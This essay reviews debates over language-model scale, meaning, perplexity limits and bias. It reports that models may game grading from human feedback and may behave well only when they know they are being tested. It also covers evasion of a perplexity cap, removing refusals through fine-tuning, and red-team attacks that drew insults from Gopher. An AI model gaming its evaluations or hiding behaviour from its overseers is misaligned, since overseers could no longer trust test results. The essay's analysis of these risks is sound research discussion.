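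When larger models comply less often with harmful requests, size may have little to do with it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out that organizations rich enough to train very large models can also afford to spend more on making them safe. Their results show how much training matters. Developers made the Dolphin and OpenHermes models by further training existing models on examples with the refusals removed, and the resulting models usually gave more harmful answers than the originals. The study also measured compliance rather than damage, so broken malware counted the same as working malware. A larger model that complies less often may still do more harm when it does comply.

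### Scale, algorithms and post-training

Models can improve over time for reasons other than scale. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, whether through a better design or better filtering of the training data. By 2026, people who had built their careers on scaling were crediting software with much of the improvement. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

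Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, Radar Digital reported in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally guessed too high, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But 10^26 operations is still more than 300 times what GPT-3 took, so the figure does not mean that developers have managed without scale.

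In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, despite being almost three years apart. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Lorica (2026) reported in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after their initial training but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

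Prediction has since started to improve quickly again. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated that the loss OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that the sample was small. The curve alone also doesn't show whether the improvement came from more compute, more text or better algorithms.

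Vladimir Ivanov tried to separate the effects of post-training and better text prediction in models whose parameters are public. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), he compared reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. About half of the recent improvement therefore seems to have come without a better base model. Ivanov was unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

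Dividing the credit between algorithms and scale is harder than these figures suggest, because some algorithms help only at scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer did as well as the LSTM with a sixth of the compute in experiments with about 10^15 operations, and with a twenty-eighth in experiments with about 10^17. That gain requires both the algorithm and the scale, so it makes little sense to ask how much of it belongs to each.

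These measurements all concern ability. The red-teaming study suggests that reducing harm also depends on combining size with post-training, since size helped only the models trained on human feedback. A company that enlarged its models but neglected their post-training could not expect the same benefit.

### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI had published its losses as part of a proposal to restrain progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to agree on "common limits", measured partly by perplexity, which they would not cross until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc (2026) reported the plan on 23 November in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Davidmanheim (2026) gives a longer extract in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. In that extract, Pachocki argued that new and surprising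 abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expected more of them soon, without knowing what they would be, and expected current ways of checking models to get worse.

This recalls the question Bender and colleagues asked in 2021. A leader of the company that made GPT-3 now agrees that models should not simply keep growing in power, but he is concerned about what they can do rather than their prejudice or electricity use. He would also limit a result of training rather than inputs such as model size. McCandlish similarly pointed out that laws that apply only above 10^26 operations can miss some powerful models. Anthropic has proposed lowering that threshold to 10^25.

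Perplexity is awkward to compare between companies. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If one model predicts a word as two tokens and another predicts it as one, with the same total loss, the first has half the loss per token even though it predicts the word equally well. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's curve in reply, but objected that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems, write code and behave well. A limit on perplexity would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems, meaning difficulties in getting a model to pursue what its developers intend.

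A company could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite, so it would satisfy any limit. They expect an auditor would catch that trick but perhaps not a subtler one. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force, then advance suddenly when it ended. They still support the proposal, preferably with limits on algorithmic progress as well, because they think AI development urgently needs to slow down.

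### When ability is the danger

Larsen and his co-authors are among the safety researchers who fit neither side of the 2021 dispute. These researchers accept that scaling works, often more readily than its commercial supporters do, and expect the danger to grow for that reason. They would worry as much about a better algorithm as about a larger model, because they think the harm depends on what a system can do, not on how many parameters it has.

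Paul Christiano has long warned that AI systems could take control from people. His warning is especially awkward for the optimists because he helped invent training on human feedback and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The worry is that this training rewards a model for earning high scores rather than for helping people, and that a capable enough model may learn to game the grading. If so, the method that made larger models harder to provoke in 2022 could become less reliable as models grow more capable.

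Larsen and colleagues think the danger could grow even if base models stopped improving. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a researcher could then most likely build still more capable systems despite a limit on perplexity. They consider developers' control over their models, developers' security and society's preparations inadequate for that.

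Anthropic expects models to become much more capable. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), it reported that the length of the tasks models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, down from every seven. It thought the trend could stall but probably would not, because every ability it could measure had followed the same curve and none had yet levelled off. It also warned that a system able to build its own successor might increase the risk of people losing control.

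These researchers and the optimists disagree partly about how to interpret a good test result. When a larger model gives fewer harmful answers, optimists take it as evidence that correction is working. Pachocki expects models to become more aware that they are being evaluated, in which case some of the improvement could occur only during tests. That possibility matters little for the small models of 2022 but a great deal for systems that can work alone for hours, and counting harmful answers cannot show whether it is true.

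### What researchers believe

A 2022 survey found less faith in scaling than its prominence would suggest. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in language technology whether existing methods, scaled up with the resources that might become available this century, would solve practically every important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed. The researchers guessed, on average, that 47% of their colleagues would agree, so many of them evidently thought they were arguing against a popular opinion.

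In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They answered well before the acceleration of 2026. The question also did not cover prejudice or false statements, so we cannot tell from the answers whether respondents expected larger models to behave better or feared the result. In the 2022 survey, 36% found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, about twice as many as thought scaling would solve their field's practical problems.

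## Can a system trained on text understand it, and do the harms depend on the answer?

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language technology researchers in the 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Bender and colleagues thought it could not. They relied on this view to argue that readers find meaning in output that has none, and that high test scores were leading research astray.

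### The octopus and the cable

The view comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), in which Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller responded to claims that language models "understand" language. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They defined meaning as a relation M between the set E of expressions in a language and the set I of communicative intents, which are the things people use expressions to convey:

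M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents people can use them to convey. If a guest says "It's cold in here" to get the host to shut a window, the host understands the guest by working out that intent from the sentence. A language model's training data contains an enormous number of expressions but no intents, and the same sentence can go with many different intents. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on expressions cannot learn meaning, however many it sees.

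They illustrated this with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

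The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's copy turned out. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but vague praise may satisfy A, who reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus fails here because it cannot connect the words to bears or sticks.

The bear episode implies that a system trained on form will fail at certain tasks, a prediction that better models can refute. The catapult episode illustrates the claim that even a successful reply means nothing to the octopus. No performance could refute this claim, because in the story the reply already succeeds.

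The prediction now looks wrong. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a plea for help against a bear and got useless continuations, whereas today's chatbots give sensible advice. They could reply that the web is full of advice about bears and the octopus had seen none. But as a commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out, they had also claimed that completing "Three plus five equals" correctly was beyond "any pure LM". The same year they made that claim, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost without error.

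### The phrase and its definition

Bender and colleagues coined the term "stochastic parrot" for a language model in 2021. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and to parrot is to repeat without understanding. They described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in its training data, according to probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used a similar phrase, "randomized parrots", but "stochastic parrot" caught on, and the American Dialect Society voted it the AI-related word of the year for 2023.

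In the same passage, they denied that what a model writes rests on an intention to communicate, on a model of the world or on an idea of what the reader is thinking. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Salvaggio, who defends the paper, found the claim about readers hardest to accept, because a whole industry adjusts these systems to please an imagined reader.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot". One is that language models are merely Markov chains, which pick each word by looking up how often it followed the last few. The essay rejects this claim and suggests that the 2021 definition described such a system. That is unfair to Bender and colleagues, who contrasted older models that use about five words or fewer of context with newer ones that use far more. Still, the word "haphazardly" in their definition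 encourages the misreading, and it is hard to defend as a description of a model that keeps an argument consistent over many pages.

### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Bender and Koller assumed that words get their meaning partly from their connection to things outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject this as a general account. People understand "justice", which refers to no particular object, and "aphid-sized accordion", which refers to nothing that exists. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like. Stamps made of clear glass, or too small to see, would still be stamps, because a stamp is roughly what you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore changes if "payment" comes to include credit cards.

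On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. For example, most people who use the equation relating force, mass and acceleration (f = m × a) could not say what mass ultimately is, but the equation isn't meaningless to them. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as its appearance. Someone who doesn't know that water is H2O also lacks part of the concept of water, but nobody concludes that the word means nothing to that person.

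This would help language models only if text carried some trace of the relations. Piantadosi and Hill argue that it does, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them, and a learner might similarly work back from sentences to the concepts behind them. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the structure of colour space, meaning which colours resemble which. Given a few examples connecting words to actual colours, large models could match the remaining colour words to their colours.

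Bender and Koller are too quick to conclude that, because the training data contains no intents, nothing about intents can be learned from it. A detective who has only a letter can often infer what its writer wanted.

Bender argues that understanding a sentence takes more than knowing its words. In her February 2026 lecture, she gave the example of someone who wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks whether it is raining. The other person says yes. "Oh, so you do think I should take my umbrella," says the first, and the other replies, "I didn't say that." By saying yes, the second person commits to the claim that it is raining. Whether the answer was also advice depends on the two people, their purposes and what they know about each other. Bender holds that people make meaning together in this way, and that children learn language through such interaction.

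Her example shows that the intent is not fully in the text, but people reading a letter from a stranger have the same problem, and they infer what the writer meant. It is harder to say whether a model means anything by its own output. Piantadosi and Hill thought it probable that large models do a kind of implicit planning, which would give their sentences some sort of purpose, though in 2022 this was largely conjecture. They also conceded that the models lacked experience of acting in the world and knowledge of the desires that drive how people use words.

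Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offered a different defence, which *Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing might inherit the reference in the same way. But people usually join such a community by intending to use the name as others do, so this defence still depends on whether a model can have that intention.

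### A board that the model never saw

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that researchers should settle the matter by studying what happens inside models rather than by thought experiment alone. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap. They trained a small GPT model to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "E3, D6", without showing it a board or the rules. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty.

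After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check whether the model had memorized the games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, and trained another copy on the rest. That copy's error rate on unfamiliar games was still 0.02%.

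Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the model. When a model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They trained a probe, a small separate program, to tell from these activations whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 25% or more on an untrained model, so the probe alone does not explain the low error rate. A simpler probe, which can only add up weighted activations, never got its error rate below 20%.

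A probe can find information that a model does not use. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, then let the model finish computing. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so the internal board was helping to produce them.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that did not need labelled board positions.

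The amount of data seems to have mattered. Li and colleagues also trained a model on a smaller set of roughly 112,000 championship games. It predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misread 9.4% of squares. The two datasets differ in more than size, because champions choose their moves and the moves in the larger set were random. Still, the result fits the optimists' expectation that a model trained on more text relies less on shortcuts and more on a representation of the process that produced the text.

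Critics can reply that Othello is an unusually easy case. A list of moves determines the position exactly, but sentences don't determine the facts, since people also write lies, jokes and novels. Salvaggio accepts that a language model may represent "its own world", a closed system of language, but denies that this gives it information about the state of ours. Othello moves also convey no message, so the experiment doesn't test anything about communicative intent.

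These are good reasons not to assume that findings about an Othello model apply to a chatbot. But the 2021 passage ruled out "any model of the world" on the ground that the training data could not supply one, and Li and colleagues found a counterexample in the tiny world of Othello. How far their result extends to ordinary language is an empirical question that can't be settled by the definition.

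### Signals from outside the text

Many current models learn from images as well as text, so they fall outside Bender and Koller's argument, which covers only systems trained solely to predict strings. Bender and Koller accepted that other data could teach a system meaning to the extent that the data represented communicative intent. A photograph of a coconut would let the octopus recognize one but wouldn't show it what A wants done with the coconut.

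Some supporters answer that senses cannot be essential, since blind and deafblind people understand language. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas made this point in 2021, drawing on Helen Keller's writings. Bender replied that the comparison demeans disabled people by likening them to something plainly not human. Her objection concerns the comparison's effect on people and does not show that a learner needs sight or hearing. But Keller is a poor example for the supporters, because she learned words through touch from a teacher who spent years with her, and Bender thinks a language model lacks this sort of interaction.

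Post-training that checks a model's answers is a bigger problem for the critics. If a model writes a program to sort a list, for example, a computer runs the program and the model is rewarded if the list comes out sorted. The reward depends on what the program does, which its text alone did not reveal. Bender and Koller had argued that a system trained on Java code without ever seeing it run could not learn what the code does. Readers raised a weaker version of the problem, pointing out that public code includes tests listing inputs and expected outputs. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to interpret such tests would have partial grounding. By that standard, models trained by running millions of programs have a good deal of grounding, at least in programming and mathematics.

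The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects to people still applying the phrase to current systems, which it argues are nothing like the base models the phrase described.

Salvaggio thinks much less has changed. He argues that a model that can look up whether a train has left the station is more useful, but it still receives the state of the train as text and responds with more text. That may be right about a timetable in the model's input, but it is less convincing about training on results, which changes the model itself according to whether its answers worked.

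### The proofs of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed within the week.

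Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, so the training text contained no proof to repeat. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which counts against the objection that the understanding was his and not the model's. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The model found the core algorithm for that result with no human input.

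Part of this success is due to the proof checker, which makes such long proofs possible by letting the system find and repair its errors. If a system got 99.9% of its lines right and nothing caught its mistakes, the chance that 76,000 lines in a row were all correct would be 0.999^76,000, or about 1 in 10^33. But a checker only accepts or rejects what it is given. It does not propose ideas or choose which intermediate results to try, and blind guessing would never get through the possibilities in a proof of this length.

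Lean verifies only that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which does not require knowing what a prime number is. A Lean proof is in that sense pure form, so a critic could accept everything that happened in November and still say that Claude communicated nothing and meant nothing.

This is consistent, but it concedes a lot. If manipulating form is enough to settle the most famous problem in mathematics, we can no longer infer what a system cannot do from the fact that it "only" manipulates form. The bear episode then no longer works as a general warning about ability.

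The proof supports conceptual role theory less than it may seem to. Mathematics is the theory's most favourable case, since the concept of a prime number, unlike that of a coconut or a bear, may consist entirely of its relations to other concepts. Claude, like other current models, also had extensive post-training, so its success does not show what text prediction alone could have achieved.

### How the authors read their phrase now

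In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (2026), Bender says that "stochastic parrot" describes language models and is not a hypothesis that results could disprove. Mitchell, in *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), applies the phrase to language models but not to "AI" systems in general. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* and its commenters quote her at some length. She explains that language models are built to produce short stretches of text according to what would probably come next, not to play back text verbatim. She wants the phrase to discourage people from inferring a humanlike mind from humanlike text.

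In an October 2026 interview, which appears in Chinese as 东方财富网's *“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), Gebru said that companies had added many fancy things to raw models such as GPT-3 without changing the underlying mechanism. In her view, chatbots built on language models fundamentally do not understand what they are saying. She added that people cannot count on their output even when it is factual, because of how the underlying model is built.

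Mitchell and Gebru can both be right if the "stochastic parrot" is only one part of a chatbot. But then the phrase describes little of what the whole chatbot can do.

Calling something a description does not put it beyond refutation, because descriptions can be false. What would count against this one depends on which part of it is meant:

- If it means that developers trained the model to predict text, it is true of every base model, and no ability could count against it. Only a change in training could, and post-training on checked answers is arguably such a change.
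- If it means that the model's output draws on no model of the world, then experiments like the one with Othello count against it.
- If it means that correct answers are accidents that will fail to carry over to new problems, the proofs of 2026 refute it for mathematics.

In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues proposed distinguishing real communicative intent from mere steering of a model's output by asking whether the system, or the organization deploying it, "has accountability for the truth of the utterances produced". A law could create that accountability without changing the model's parameters. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls this version of the claim about communicative intent "caged, rather than killed", because engineering progress cannot refute it, but it concerns a model's social standing and is not evidence that the model reasons badly.

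Bender has sometimes claimed more than her description supports. In a 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College, covered in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. This claim about performance is wrong, because language models do better on problems whose answers a program rewarded during training, and a toy that gives random answers would not.

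### Which harms depend on the answer?

Some readers accept the paper's warnings but reject its theory of meaning. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges suggests that the paper should have been split into at least two, one raising valid ethical concerns and another making its title's claim, which he rejects. Most of the harms do not depend on the theory. A data centre uses the same electricity, and a leaked address is just as private, whether or not the model understands anything.

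Trust in fluent text can cause harm whenever a reader relies on a convincing text that contains an error nobody answers for. This harm looks more closely tied to the theory because Bender and colleagues explained the trust by saying that readers supply a meaning that isn't there, but it could occur even if the system understood the text. The Israeli police arrested a man over a mistranslated greeting because they believed the translation. The arrest would have been just as wrong if a translator who understood Arabic well had carelessly made the same mistake.

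Gebru's own example supports the same conclusion. Her interviewer described American press accounts of a military AI system that had mistaken an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board it when an officer noticed that an AI had written the report and that it was false. Gebru called this an excellent illustration of a stochastic parrot. But she blamed companies that promote error-prone products for unsuitable uses, and people who act on intelligence they haven't verified. Both would be at fault whether or not the model understood what it wrote.

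Understanding might even increase the harm, since a swindler who understands the victim is more dangerous than a machine that produces plausible text at random. Conversely, people safely rely on pocket calculators, which understand nothing, because calculators are accurate and easy to check. Readers need to know how often a system is wrong about the kind of question they are asking, and who will correct its mistakes.

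Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, likewise argue that the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", rather than whether language models work. But they keep the parrot metaphor as a precise account of what people give up when they hand over their thinking. In *On Flocks*, Salvaggio argues that expert criticism never depended on the systems being useless, and that debating their usefulness with people who find them useful is counterproductive. He is right about criticism of emissions, hidden labour and accountability, but the comparison with a Magic 8 Ball does depend on the systems being useless as sources of answers.

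The complaint about misdirected research does depend on the claim that a system trained on text cannot understand it. Bender and colleagues asked whether a model that could "cheat its way through" tests of understanding had taught researchers anything of value about machine understanding, or had led them "down the garden path".

In 2021 they had good evidence. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao had reported in 2019 that BERT scored 77% on a test of reasoning about arguments, only three points below untrained people. The model was relying on clues in the wording, such as the word "not" appearing more often in the correct answer. When Niven and Kao added a mirrored version of each question so that these clues cancelled out, BERT's score fell to the level of guessing.

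That result shows that one high score was misleading, but not that the whole line of research was misguided. The same approach, greatly enlarged and combined with post-training, has since produced original mathematics that giveaways in a test cannot explain. If "anything of value" includes systems that can solve new problems, the research has produced something of value. A critic can maintain the original complaint only by holding that such systems still understand nothing and that understanding was the goal.

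A narrower complaint, about scientific insight, has held up better. Bender and colleagues cited the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, who had warned that researchers using language models may have to give up on theoretical insight and treat the models as "just some convenient technology". The Othello experiments show that insight is possible when the model's world is a 64-square board with known rules. Nobody has yet explained in comparable detail how a model with billions of parameters follows an ordinary conversation.

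## Do larger models produce more prejudice and abuse, or less?

Larger models produce more prejudice and abuse in some tests and less in others. Larger base models are more likely than smaller ones to respond abusively to abusive text, but they are no more abusive when unprovoked. Post-training reduces open prejudice, and in two experiments it worked best on the largest models. The strongest result for the critics is that larger models showed more hidden prejudice against speakers of African American English, and training on human feedback did not remove it. These experiments are a good test of what the critics predicted in 2021, but they are a poor guide to the models of 2026 because the newest language model tested was a June 2023 version of GPT-4.

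### Whose writing reaches a model

Bender and colleagues expected prejudice because a training set depends on who writes online, who stays on the large platforms, which pages crawlers find and which pages filters remove. For example, 67% of Reddit's American users were men, and only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls in surveys.

One study that Bender and colleagues cited documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who were receiving death threats but left up the accounts making them. Crawlers also tend to miss blogs with few links, including some where older adults in the United States and Britain write about age discrimination.

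OpenAI's filter for GPT-3's web text removed a lot of gibberish, but nobody measured what else it removed. Google used a list of about 400 "bad" words to clean C4, the dataset used to train Switch-C.

Bender and colleagues concluded that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training text than in the population. Their figures don't quite show this, because they cover the writers' demographics rather than the content of the text. Wikipedia's editors are mostly men, but they must follow neutrality rules and may well produce less misogyny than a gender-balanced group on an unmoderated forum.

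The effect of the word list is easier to measure. Dodge, Sap and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, rebuilt C4 without the list and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). The list had removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. To find out whose English the list had removed, they used a program trained to recognize dialects on 60 million tweets and census data on race and ethnicity for the places the tweets came from.

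| Dialect assigned by the program | Share of its documents that the list removed | Share of the documents left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

This confirms that the filter affected some groups much more than others, but it explains little of the shortage of African American English. These figures imply that the dialect would have made up only about 0.11% of the documents even without the filter. Either the earlier steps had already excluded nearly all of it, or a program trained on tweets fails to recognize it in longer and more formal writing. The program also detects dialect rather than the author's race, so it would probably count a Black journalist's article in standard English as White-aligned.

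The list removed much more than pornography. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary, and only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a small manual check, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

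Dodge and colleagues also traced one prejudice from the training text to a model. They asked a question-answering model, which Google had originally trained on C4, questions such as which of two women of different ethnicities was a bad driver. Across 294,000 questions about 15 ethnicities, "Jewish" was among those the model treated most favourably and "Arab" among those it treated least favourably. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in articles from the New York Times, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera.

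Dodge and colleagues cautioned that their finding does not prove the text caused the model's prejudice. The finding still suggests that a developer could reduce a particular bias by choosing different sources, although they thought balancing many biases at once this way would be very hard.

### When a dataset grows

Goldberg's argument about size implies that a small collection made the same way as C4 would have the same gaps. To connect the gaps with scale, the critics need evidence that collections get worse as they grow. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, looked for it in two public collections of web images with captions, LAION-400M and the English-language LAION-2B-en, which have about 400 million and 2 billion entries. Developers use these to train image models, not language models, but the captions come from Common Crawl, which also supplied most of GPT-3's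 text.

The researchers took 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two collections. They used a program to score each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and counted those that scored above 0.5 on any of the three. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of the audit, reports that the share of such captions was 0.298% in the smaller collection and 0.344% in the larger, a relative rise of about 15%. The later version puts the increase at "nearly 12%". If the shares hold for the whole collections, the number of such captions rose from about 1.2 million to about 6.9 million.

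The rise in the rate is small but too large to be an accident of sampling, though its cause is less certain. Birhane and colleagues suspected that the larger crawl had drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of the web. They also noted that LAION had lowered the minimum score for how closely a caption must match its image from 0.30 to 0.28. Both explanations are distinct from size itself, but someone who wants five times as much data may have to lower the standard to get it. Bender and her co-authors were worried about this connection between scale and poor text.

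The program's hatefulness scores are also debatable. It gave 0.90 to a caption claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which many readers would call partisan rather than hateful. Such errors need not affect the comparison between the two collections, but they make the absolute numbers unreliable.

Training on a collection with worse captions does not always produce a worse model. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarizes a 2024 experiment in which researchers had 14 image models, each trained on one collection or the other, label photographs of faces. Moving to the larger collection raised the probability of labelling Black men as "criminal" by 65% and Latino men by 69% in some large models, but lowered it in some smaller ones. The effect of more data evidently depended on the model, so neither side can claim a general rule from these results.

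### Base models of different sizes

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard early test of abuse in language models, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had models continue the first half. A program called Perspective API then scored the continuations for toxicity, which is roughly how likely a reader is to find a comment so rude or disrespectful that they would leave the discussion. Each model continued every first half 25 times, and the researchers recorded how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

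When the beginning was harmless, the smallest GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 48% of the time and GPT-3 did so 50% of the time. When the beginning was itself toxic, the figures were 88% and 87%. GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters, so the difference in size had almost no effect. (A figure of 50% sounds alarming, but it describes the worst of 25 attempts. If every beginning carried the same risk, it would mean that about 2.7% of single continuations were toxic.)

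The training text mattered much more. GPT-1, a model about as small as that GPT-2, scored 60% on harmless beginnings, and Gehman and colleagues found a lot of toxicity in the books OpenAI had used to train it. They also trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web pages, which lowered its figure from 48% to 23%, while further training on toxic pages raised it to 77%. Forbidding the model to write words from a list of obscenities and slurs lowered the figure only from 48% to 43%. The further training changed the text but not the model's size, so it is good evidence that abuse comes from the content of the text.

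GPT-2 and GPT-3 differ in more than size, though. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind made a cleaner comparison in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). They trained six models, ranging from 44 million parameters to 280 billion (Gopher), on the same collection of text for 300 billion tokens each, so the models differed only in the number of parameters and the compute that goes with it.

Models of different sizes continued a tenth of the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. More toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, and this tendency grew stronger with model size until it levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. When the models wrote without a prompt, their toxicity was low, did not grow with size, and was slightly below that of the training text. This counts against the fear that models amplify the abuse in their training text, at least when nobody steers them towards it.

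If larger models match hostile text more closely because they predict better, they should also match a polite context more closely, and they did. Rae and colleagues put a description of a respectful assistant at the start of the input and then asked toxic questions. Toxicity no longer rose with size, and from 117 million parameters up it tended to fall slightly, except on the most toxic questions. But the protection was weak. In a parallel study, researchers used Gopher to generate attacks on the version given this description. The attacks got that version to produce discriminatory jokes and insults to the user, sometimes after its replies had mentioned that its instructions forbade such things.

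Larger models were also better at recognizing abuse. Given 20 labelled examples, Gopher scored 0.76 at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The smaller models did about as well as chance, or worse. A moderator could use this ability to catch abuse, but Gopher's classifications were biased against some groups mentioned in the comments. Programs built only for this task also did much better.

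Prejudice followed a different pattern from abuse. Rae and colleagues found no clear trend with size in how strongly the models connected occupations with men or women, or in how positively they wrote about people of different races, religions, countries and occupations. Changing "was" to "is" in the test sentence was enough to alter the gender result. Larger models were better at working out whom a pronoun refers to, but they still did worse when the answer went against a stereotype than when it fit one.

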